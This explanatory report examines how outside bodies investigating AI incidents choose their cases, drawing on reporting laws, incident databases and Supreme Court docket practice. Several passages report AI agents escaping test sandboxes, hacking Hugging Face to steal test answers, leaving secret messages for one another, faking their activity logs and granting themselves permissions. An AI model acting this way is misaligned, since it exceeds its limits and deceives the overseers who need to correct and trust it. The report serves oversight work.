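# How External AI Oversight Bodies Should Select the Incidents They Investigate

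## Who investigates AI incidents and why they must choose

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not. Organisations outside the companies that build AI systems have begun to investigate both, but they can examine very few cases closely. How they choose those cases affects what everyone else believes about the ones they don't examine.

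An episode from 2026 shows how the definitions apply. The AI developer Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had stayed secure. On those facts, the episode was a near miss, or at most an incident with very slight harm.

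The US federal agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA) define incidents differently. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents (systems that independently carry out tasks in software) take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator has set. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the developer. The visa applications therefore look like both a control incident and a near miss, and a federal count of incidents will not match a count based on harm.

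### Reporting, recording, investigating and enforcing

Four activities go on around an incident, and public debate often runs them together.

Reporting means that someone who knows of an event tells an organisation that ought to know. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Regulations require mandatory reports, individuals and groups may make voluntary reports under published guidelines, and citizen reports come from the public, journalists and watchdogs.

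Recording an incident means entering it in a database in a form that allows comparison with others. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue running since 2020, held roughly 1,600 incidents by the middle of 2026. Such entries usually establish that something happened and roughly who was involved, but seldom why it happened. CSET also warns that uneven data may be useless for statistics, citing voluntary reporting in American healthcare, which left incidents out and produced records that nobody could compare.

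Investigating an incident means finding its causes. Under the October guidance, developers examining their own incidents should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. An outside investigator has to do much the same work with less knowledge of the system and, usually, less access to it.

Enforcement means deciding whether someone broke a law and imposing a consequence. It can end well before anyone explains the incident, since a regulator that has proved a breach or settled the case has no further need to know why a model behaved as it did. Prosecutors may also have no case to bring over an incident that could teach a great deal. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the main US anti-hacking statute requires proof that an attacker intentionally entered a computer without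 authorisation, and that an AI system acting by itself leaves no clear responsible party.

Reporting an AI incident does not guarantee an investigation. When agents built by the AI developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company notified the EU authorities. But the EU regime does not require an independent external investigation of such an event, as the think tank GovAI notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

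### The bodies and their powers

In this report, an investigating body is an organisation outside the developer that examines incidents in depth and reports its findings. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had created a body whose main job was to investigate AI incidents, so organisations set up for other purposes do this work.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to it without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can also demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, restrict the model's sale, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not have to use these powers after any given incident. Fischer and Presta write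 that the Office found OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. But on 4 December Bloomberg still described formal investigations as planned, so the earlier step was probably a preliminary inquiry.

The UK AI Security Institute is close to the opposite case. It is a government research body, not a regulator, and it needs developers' agreement to access models and logs. Its strength is that its staff can run models and repeat experiments. In July 2026, a model in one of the Institute's own tests submitted malicious code to a real software project. The Institute replayed the scenario under varied conditions and published the results in October as "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident". It had run the original test itself, which is an advantage few outside investigators have.

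Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no US federal law clearly required a company to report that its agents had broken out of a test. The White House has tried to fill this gap through its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, which told developers in October that they must disclose incidents at once. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) connects this demand to Anthropic's disclosure of incidents involving government systems. The task force started work on a 120-day clock, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. At their first formal meeting, its members assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out a process for companies to alert federal officials to breaches, hacks and other incidents, as Hoefer recounts.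 Such a process would bring cases to the government, but it would not by itself give anyone the staff or legal power to find out why an incident happened.

The October guidance offers a second federal channel. It sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly, and opens routes for reporting both incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

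The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can compel a company to produce documents and testimony when it suspects unfair or deceptive practices. In October, it confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. The legal issue is how a company treated consumers and what it told them, so a model's inner workings matter only where they bear on that.

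State authorities mostly receive reports. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek civil penalties. The office reviews the reports, which falls short of investigating the incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the triage of incident information among the design choices California makes in implementing the law. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois shorten the reporting window to 72 hours, but neither takes effect until the start of 2027.

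Private organisations have done some of the deepest investigations so far, on terms that the developer sets. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigate the Hugging Face breach. GovAI says the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors usually check whether a company's controls meet a standard, and they would need different skills and a different contract to explain a particular failure.

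Several proposals would create a body to investigate AI incidents. CSET has recommended an independent agency that would look for the root causes of significant AI incidents and issue safety recommendations. On 24 September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). GovAI would require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, but its summary does not specify the threshold.

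### The bills before Congress

Two other bills deal with incident reports, but neither had become law by early December 2026. The House was slow with AI legislation generally. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the floor. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

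The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Under the July version, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The largest developers would also retain a licensed private verifier with access to unredacted records at any time, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The summary describes no power for the Under Secretary to investigate the causes of a reported incident. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text still to follow. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill and two new proposals, the SAFE AI Act and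 the MONITOR Act, would each set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Unlike the July version, none of the three would override stronger state laws.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9477, is narrower. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 25 June. It would give developers of designated models seven days to report dangerous behaviour, capabilities or security breaches to the Secretary of Commerce. It also covers near misses in which luck, or somebody other than the developer, prevented serious harm. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, take testimony under oath and conduct investigations, but only to enforce the Act. These powers would let the Secretary check whether a company had reported what it should, but the bill does not provide for a study of why the company's model went wrong.

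### Why in-depth investigation is scarce

The visa episode shows how much work an investigation can take. An outside investigator would need the model's logs from May and August, a copy of the model as it was then, the test environment that failed to load, and engineers willing to explain them. A model given the same task twice may act differently, so a single rerun proves little. The investigator would have to repeat the test many times, changing one condition after another, before saying with any confidence what made the model look for the live site.

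Few organisations have people who can investigate AI incidents. When the European Commission set up the AI Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff in five units. Only two of those units, one for regulation and compliance and one for safety, had work related to incidents. In the United States, the obvious home for such expertise is the AI centre at NIST, long known as CAISI. Senior staff have recently left the centre, and one critic's forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points to their departure and calls the centre under-resourced.

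The closest available guide to an AI oversight body's caseload is the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 to study major computer intrusions and dissolved in January 2025. The board published three reports, or about one a year. At that pace, an AI board would investigate about ten incidents in a decade, while the AI Incident Database already lists about 1,600. A larger staff could investigate more, but no plausible budget would cover them all.

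Investigators are also constrained by their access to evidence. Developers hold the logs and the models, and outside Europe an investigator who wants them for safety purposes mostly has to rely on developers to share them voluntarily. Even a cooperative company may no longer have the evidence the investigator needs. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent behind it.

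Delay makes this worse, because the developer may have changed the model, the safeguards or both by the time an outsider can start work. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test.

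### The question, and four reasons to choose

A body's pool is the set of incidents and near misses it knows of and could investigate, and its docket is the set it does investigate. The docket is discretionary if nothing obliges the body to take any particular case, and the rule or habit it then uses to choose cases from the pool is its selection rule. The questions are which selection rule an investigating body should adopt, and how much developers, regulators and the public can then conclude about the pool from the docket. Some supreme courts have chosen their own cases for a century, and much of the research on this problem concerns them.

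Which incidents a body should investigate depends first on what it wants from an investigation. If it wants to learn, it should look for learning value, meaning how much investigating one case is likely to improve decisions about all the others. If it wants to deter, it may pick the case whose exposure would most change how developers behave. Some bodies want redress for injured people, who often cannot get the facts themselves. Others need to reassure a public that has lost confidence in a technology or in the people supervising it.

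These aims can lead a body to select different cases. Suppose it can conduct only one investigation this year and has four incidents to choose from, all invented for this example.

In the first case, an AI agent escapes from a developer's test through a flaw in a monitoring tool and takes a small firm's website down for an hour. The developer has compensated the firm. A dozen other developers use the same tool, and nobody understands the flaw.

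In the second, a developer discovers that its assistant has exposed customers' private messages. The fault is familiar and easy to fix, and few outsiders read any of the messages. But the company says nothing for four months, until a journalist finds out.

In the third incident, a city's benefits software wrongly cuts payments to 300 families. No one else uses the software and the supplier made an honest mistake, but the families cannot get the records they need to claim their money back.

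In the fourth, an AI dispatch system sends an ambulance to the wrong address and the patient dies. The incident leads the national news for a week. The supplier publishes its logs within days, traces the error to an out-of-date street register, withdraws the system and offers the family a settlement.

The body scores each case from 0 to 3 for how well an investigation would serve each aim.

| Incident | Learn | Deter | Redress | Reassure | Total |
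|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape through the shared tool | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Concealed leak of messages | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Wrongly cut benefits | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Misdirected ambulance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A different incident ranks first under each aim. A body that weighs the four aims equally would choose the concealed leak, which scores 7 points. If it counts learning twice, the leak and the escape tie at 8, and if it counts learning three times, the escape wins by 11 to 9. These scores are made up, and real incidents are more likely to score well on several aims at once, as the Hugging Face breach would. But the choice of any body with more than one aim still depends on how it weights them, even if it has never written the weights down.

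An oversight body's legal powers partly determine how much weight it gives each goal. The FTC's powers favour deterrence and redress, while a research institute that cannot impose sanctions is better placed to learn from incidents. Moran's bill openly gives up some deterrence and redress in the hope of more candid reports. It would keep a developer's incident report out of lawsuits and out of regulatory action against that developer, except action to enforce the reporting duty itself. Such a rule addresses a problem that Hoefer describes, which is that a frank account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

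Choosing one incident also means leaving another uninvestigated, and the published report will not show the consequences. If the body takes the ambulance case because the public is frightened, it will probably confirm what the supplier has already said, and some people will feel safer, but the flaw in the monitoring tool will remain at the dozen other developers.

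## Which incidents reach an investigator at all

In that example, the body already knew about all four incidents. In practice, a body can learn of an incident only if somebody notices the event, recognises that an AI system played a part in it, and then reports it to an authority or makes it public. If any of these steps fails, no selection rule can pick the incident.

Different oversight bodies also learn of different incidents. Under California's SB 53, developers report to the state rather than the public, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Reports in the EU also go to the authorities. A regulator may therefore have cases that no auditor has seen, and an auditor working inside a company may know of near misses that haven't reached any regulator.

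### Noticing the event

Developers watch their systems with automated monitors. Fast filters check a model's inputs and outputs, slower ones re-examine whatever those flag, and periodic reviews go through stored logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure covers only known incidents, so monitors probably miss a larger share.

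Some harms are spread so thinly that neither the developer nor the business running the system can see them, and they surface only if the people affected complain. Near misses are even harder to detect because nobody has a loss to complain about. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

Even a long and busy episode can go unnoticed. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages on it for two months, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, no monitoring caught them. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks by then.

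Developers see even less when they publish a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it on their own computers. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting duties should therefore extend along the whole supply chain, to the firms that build on a model and put it to use.

Late discovery also adds to the loss of evidence. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, summarises the European Commission's reasoning that systems may have overwritten the signs leading up to an incident before the provider learns of it.

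### Recognising it as an AI incident

People who notice a failure may not know that AI caused it, or whose AI it was. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,001 incidents from public databases, of which 3,828 involved malicious actors or misuse. For 1,706 of those 3,828, the records named no organisation that had provided or deployed the system. An investigator who took up such a case would not know whom to ask for the logs.

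Companies may also record evidence of incidents under other names. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws without calling them incidents or harms, in a legal climate where a written record of harm can help a plaintiff. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and has spent eight years asking companies to share such material, with little success.

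The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that no clear line separates AI from other algorithms, so the database's editors accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows as new kinds of case arrive. This is sensible for a catalogue of a changing technology, but the editors might now accept an event they rejected in 2020, which makes comparisons between years less reliable.

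### What the law requires developers to report

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties that use the phrase "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law meant to protect fundamental rights;
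- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four require the harm to have happened, so near misses fall outside the definition.

Article 73 applies this definition to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants. Providers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report anything else. Article 73 does not cover general-purpose models as such. The European Commission (2025) stated in draft guidance that these models come under a separate duty in Article 55(1)(c), which covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the most powerful ones.

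Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days, but a code of practice that OpenAI has signed in full sets one of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web identifies two gaps. First, there is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that has no concrete result. Second, the duties begin only when a developer places a model on the market, so it is unclear whether they cover models still in the laboratory.

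California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

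The law treats a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause damage above $1 billion. Only the deception category includes events that have not yet harmed anyone. That category has an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED interprets the exception as covering the kind of safety test OpenAI was running in July. The wording is narrower, because a test designed to measure hacking skill is not obviously designed to elicit deception of the developer.

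New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. Lawmakers dropped an earlier version that tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

| Rule | Near misses | Events during testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | Not a developer's in-house test of a general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not under the Act's definition, though the code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches may catch some | Doubtful if the model has never been on the market |
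| SB 53 (California) | Only deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, except deception in a test designed to elicit it |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California | As in California |

### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known AI incident of 2026 met none of these definitions clearly. In May and June, OpenAI was training research models in closed computing environments meant to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and saw agents reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or what it meant. Their teams repaired the faults they had found, and testing resumed.

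The tests measured how well the models could hack, so OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers. By 8 July agents had found a new way onto the internet. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face looking for the test answers, and took a limited amount of private data. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

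Hugging Face staff were the first to detect the intrusion, and they stopped it without knowing where it had come from. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI's investigators connected the two events on 20 July, and OpenAI informed Hugging Face and the public the next day.

OpenAI (2026) presented that first statement as preliminary. A week later the company added that its models had used accounts on four other services during the breach, and that the more capable model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The full technical report followed on 26 August, alongside one by METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety.

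Mission Local reports that OpenAI gave the outside investigators 18 days of activity to examine, from 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes both the sighting in late May and the detection on 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. Under these limits, they could say a good deal about the agents but very little about the company.

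California received no mandatory report of the hack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Neither remark identifies the missing element, but two lawyers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), had already gone through the candidates in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They note that three of the four categories require physical injury or catastrophe, and that the breach caused neither, which leaves deception. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving the developer. But they might only have been using every means available, and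 the facts public in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. Arnold and Llerena thought the last element would be the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited damage falls far short of mass injury.

The METR report, published 16 days after the hearing, described agents leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived their developer, but it does little to settle whether catastrophic risk had risen. It also supports Arnold and Llerena's complaint about the law's design. Whether a developer must report an incident depends on facts that often only an investigation would establish, even though the purpose of reporting is to make such facts known.

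OpenAI had voluntarily told the EU about the breach, and Anthropic about a separate set of intrusions. The AI Office then sent both companies requests for more information on security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. OpenAI's statement that the main model was never meant for release is relevant to that dispute because the reporting duty starts when a model is placed on the market. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

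California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that company officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of the "full universe of incidents" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If that is right, the state knows roughly how many cases there are but very little about most of them. Hugging Face had a capable security team, which announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were behind it, but a loss of control that stays inside a developer's network has no outside victim to report it.

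### What public databases catch

Where the law requires no report, outsiders depend mostly on public databases, and the three largest define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms. AIAAIC accepts publicly known events that cause or could cause harm. The OECD runs a monitor that groups news reports, and it uses the word "incident" only for harm that has occurred. An agent's harmless escape from a test could be an incident in the first two databases and a "hazard" in the OECD's.

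The people who know most about the causes of an incident rarely write its entry in the AI Incident Database. Most of the database's top contributors come from civil society, as Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, and developers have not contributed on a comparable scale.

Allmendinger and colleagues tested how much companies disclose about AI risks. After merging duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from all three databases, dated January 2016 to September 2026. In filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers used an AI model to sort the incidents and the passages about AI in 18,229 filings into 24 types of risk. The model agreed closely with a human coder on a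 sample of 100 incidents. The researchers then checked whether the company behind each incident had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next filing.

Most of the incidents were excluded before the comparison. In 6,771 of them, no company that files with the SEC had provided or deployed the system, and another 329 lacked a suitable filing before or after the event. Of the remaining 1,901 incidents, the companies had disclosed the type of risk both before and after in 845, only afterwards in 99, only beforehand in 7, and at neither time in 950, or half.

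Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. These figures make the companies look more open than they were, because a general warning about inaccurate chatbots counts as disclosure. The companies reported the incident itself in just 33 cases, or 1.7%. An investigator who relied on securities filings would learn what kinds of trouble companies expect, but almost nothing about particular incidents.

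When the study narrowed its pool from 9,001 incidents to 1,901, the share involving malicious use fell from 43% to 8%, mainly because so many of those records name no company. The share involving failures and limitations of AI systems rose from 13% to 30%, although nobody set out to favour malfunctions over misuse. Treating the smaller set as typical of the larger would be selection bias. The 9,001 incidents were also a filtered set, since the databases rely on media coverage. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that this over-represents large companies in English-speaking markets.

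### Incidents gathered from public posts

One way to avoid relying on news coverage is to collect evidence from users directly. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for signs of scheming, which they define as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its users or developers do not share. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction to stop. They looked only at posts with an image or a link to a shared chat, so that they would have a transcript to examine.

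The search covered five months, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, and returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap AI model discarded 94.6% of them as irrelevant. A stronger model scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents. Nearly three quarters of these incidents scored exactly 5, and only one reached 8. In that case, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.

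Most of the harm was slight or reversible, although some users permanently lost years of files. The AI Incident Database had recorded only a small fraction of the 698 incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute this to reporters' preference for stories that are new, emotional or fatal, since a coding assistant that quietly gives itself extra permissions is seldom any of these. Their own method is also biased, because X attracts technology professionals and many employees cannot post transcripts from work. Screenshots can also be faked.

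### Why counts follow attention

The monthly number of incidents in that study rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. It is tempting to conclude that AI systems were misbehaving almost five times as often. But the number of incidents on record is a product of several things:

recorded incidents = events × share noticed × share recognised as AI × share reported or publicised

Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen each month. People notice half of them, trace half of those to AI and publicise one in ten of these, which puts 25 on record. If journalists then take an interest and publicise three in ten, the record rises to 75 with no change in the systems. Even if the number of events had halved, the record would still have risen, to about 38.

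Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for growing discussion of AI. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7 over the same period, and general complaints about AI rose by a factor of 1.3, so more discussion cannot explain the whole increase. The share of screened posts with credible evidence roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. AI systems may have behaved worse, but several new agent products came out during those months, so more people were giving AI systems tasks in which they could do damage. Users may also have learned to post better evidence. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need the number of interactions in which nothing went wrong, which only the developers have.

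Attention can also lead people to look for older incidents. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The German wiki episode began in the spring and became public in September. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would therefore show a surge after July, although some of those incidents happened earlier. Databases cannot always correct for this. Allmendinger and colleagues could determine when the harm began for 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents, but had only the date of the record for the other 865.

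Incident reporting is better measured in aviation. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. When reporting is that complete, a change in the number of reports mostly reflects a change in the number of collisions. Neither of the AI studies could calculate an equivalent reporting rate.

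### One fault in thousands of deployments

Incidents are harder to count when one fault does a little damage in many places. In an invented case, an update to a general-purpose model causes a bookkeeping assistant used by 6,000 small firms to misread one type of invoice. Each firm loses about €40 before the next update happens to remove the fault, for a total of about €240,000.

This case would probably fail every filter. The developer's monitors look for harmful content and strange activity, not wrong figures in a ledger that otherwise looks normal. An owner who spots the missing €40 is likely to blame a typing error. The high-risk rules in Article 73 do not obviously cover bookkeeping. Under Article 55, a €40 loss is not serious harm to property. The combined loss of €240,000 might be, but the definition does not specify whether to add the losses together. The California and New York laws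 would require more than $1 billion in damage. Reporters would not find the case newsworthy, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues' method would correctly class any post about it on X as an ordinary error. The most likely record is a few dozen complaints in a support queue, the kind of record McGregor says companies keep private.

If the case did get through, the databases might count it in different ways. Counting each harmful event separately gives 6,000 incidents. The OECD's definition also covers a "series of events", which would make the whole case one incident. Allmendinger and colleagues count an ongoing episode and any lawsuits that follow as a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents among the field's open problems. Some cases are settled by custom. For example, everyone treats the Hugging Face breach as one incident, although some 700 agents took part and the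 models also used accounts on four other services.

Suppose an investigating body picked one incident at random from a pool containing the bookkeeping fault and the roughly 1,600 entries in the AI Incident Database. If the fault counted as 6,000 incidents, the body would pick it 79% of the time. If it counted as one, the chance would be less than 0.1%, the same as for a single wrong invoice at a single firm.

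Neither result is satisfactory. One investigation is enough to find a shared cause, but repairing it does more good when more firms are affected. The pool should therefore hold one entry for each fault, with a count of the places where it occurred. Nobody knows which harms share a fault until someone has looked into them, so a body could begin by grouping reports that involve the same product, version and symptom, and split the entry later if an investigation found two faults behind it.

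## How courts with discretionary dockets choose their cases

Even if each fault is entered only once, an investigating body will have more cases than it can take up. The US Supreme Court has had the same problem for more than a century, and researchers have studied its choice of cases more than any other court's. The findings below have been shown only for that Court. Applying them to AI incidents is an inference, and the differences between courts and investigators limit it.

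### How the Supreme Court gained control of its docket

For its first hundred years, the Supreme Court had to decide every case properly brought before it. In 1891 Congress created regional courts of appeals and made their rulings final in some kinds of dispute, such as patent and tax cases. The Supreme Court could still review one of these cases by issuing a writ of certiorari, which orders the lower court to send up its records.

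Chief Justice William Howard Taft made certiorari, previously a fallback, the normal route to the Supreme Court. Hartnett (2026), in *Still Questioning Certiorari*, recounts that Taft wanted "absolute and arbitrary discretion" over everything except constitutional cases. Taft and his colleagues drafted a bill, and he lobbied Congress and wrote the passage praising the idea in President Coolidge's first State of the Union address. The resulting Judiciary Act of 1925 gave the Court discretion over many constitutional cases too.

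The justices had won Congress over with promises. They said that each of them considered every petition, that the Court discussed and voted on all of them, that no constitutional question of real merit would escape review, and that four votes out of nine would always be enough to take a case. Hartnett finds that the Court still keeps only the last of these promises.

In 1988 Congress let the US Supreme Court decline nearly all the cases it had still been obliged to hear. The number of cases the Court disposed of then fell, from an average of 272 a year in the three terms before the change to 222 in the three terms from 1989, according to *Certiorari in Important Cases* (Narechania 2022). New justices may explain part of the fall, but a legislature should not assume that giving an investigating body complete discretion will lead to more investigations.

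### From petition to decision

To bring a case to the Court, the side that lost in a federal court of appeals or a state's highest court files a petition for certiorari, which explains why the justices should hear it. The winning side can file a brief opposing the petition, and interest groups can add *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court") briefs.

Most justices pool the work of reading petitions, as Lane, Schoenherr and colleagues describe in *Judicial Discretion and U.S. Supreme Court Agenda Setting*. The Court's Clerk assigns each petition at random to one of the participating justices. A law clerk in that justice's office, usually a recent graduate on a one-year appointment, then writes a memo recommending a grant or a denial. Every justice in the pool receives the same memo. In October 2018, only Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch were outside the pool.

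The Chief Justice then starts the discuss list, which contains the petitions the justices will discuss at their private conference. Any justice can add a petition, and nobody can remove one. The Court denies all the others without discussing them. At the conference the justices vote, and under the "rule of four" the Court grants any petition that gets at least four votes. The Court publishes a list of grants and denials, normally without disclosing the votes or giving reasons. A denial leaves the lower court's ruling in force but is not a judgment on whether it was right.

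Lane and colleagues report that the Supreme Court has received an average of about 8,000 petitions a term since 2000, placed 500 on its discuss list and granted 80, but these figures come from a 2017 source. Filings have since fallen by roughly half, to a little over 4,000 in the 2023 term. The Court said in 2023 that it denied about 97% of petitions without any joint discussion. For the term that began in October 2025, the unofficial Supreme Court Case Tracker listed 71 cases in May 2026.

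### What predicts a grant

The U.S. Supreme Court's Rule 10 sets out the official criteria. The justices are more likely to take a case if lower courts disagree about a point of federal law, if a lower court has contradicted a Supreme Court decision, or if the case raises an important federal question that the Court has not settled but should.

Disagreement matters because federal law is supposed to be the same everywhere. If two courts of appeals read a statute differently, a defendant in Kansas City, Missouri, may get a different result from one across the state line in Kansas City, Kansas. But the Court resolves only about a third of these conflicts, according to research by Beim and Rader that Narechania cites.

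To measure what influences the justices, Lane and colleagues randomly sampled 360 petitions that had reached the discuss list between the 1986 and 1993 terms. All came from federal courts of appeals, and the sample excluded death penalty cases and petitions from people too poor to pay the filing fee. The researchers estimated how the chance of a grant changed when one feature of a petition varied and the others stayed at typical values.

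| Petition on the discuss list | Estimated chance of a grant |
|---|---|
| No clear conflict and no amicus briefs | 32% |
| One brief in favour of review | 36% |
| Five briefs in favour of review | 55% |
| One brief against review | 46% |
| Clear conflict between courts | 69% |

A brief against review appears to make the Court more likely to take the case, even though the group filing it wants the opposite. Interest groups have limited money, and most wait until the Court has taken a case before they file a brief. A group that pays for one earlier, on either side, shows the justices that it expects the outcome to matter. The estimate for one opposing brief is imprecise, ranging from 31% to 61%.

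The justices were also more likely to grant review when the federal government supported it, and less likely when the government opposed it. The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court, asks for review selectively, and the justices have learned to trust that selection.

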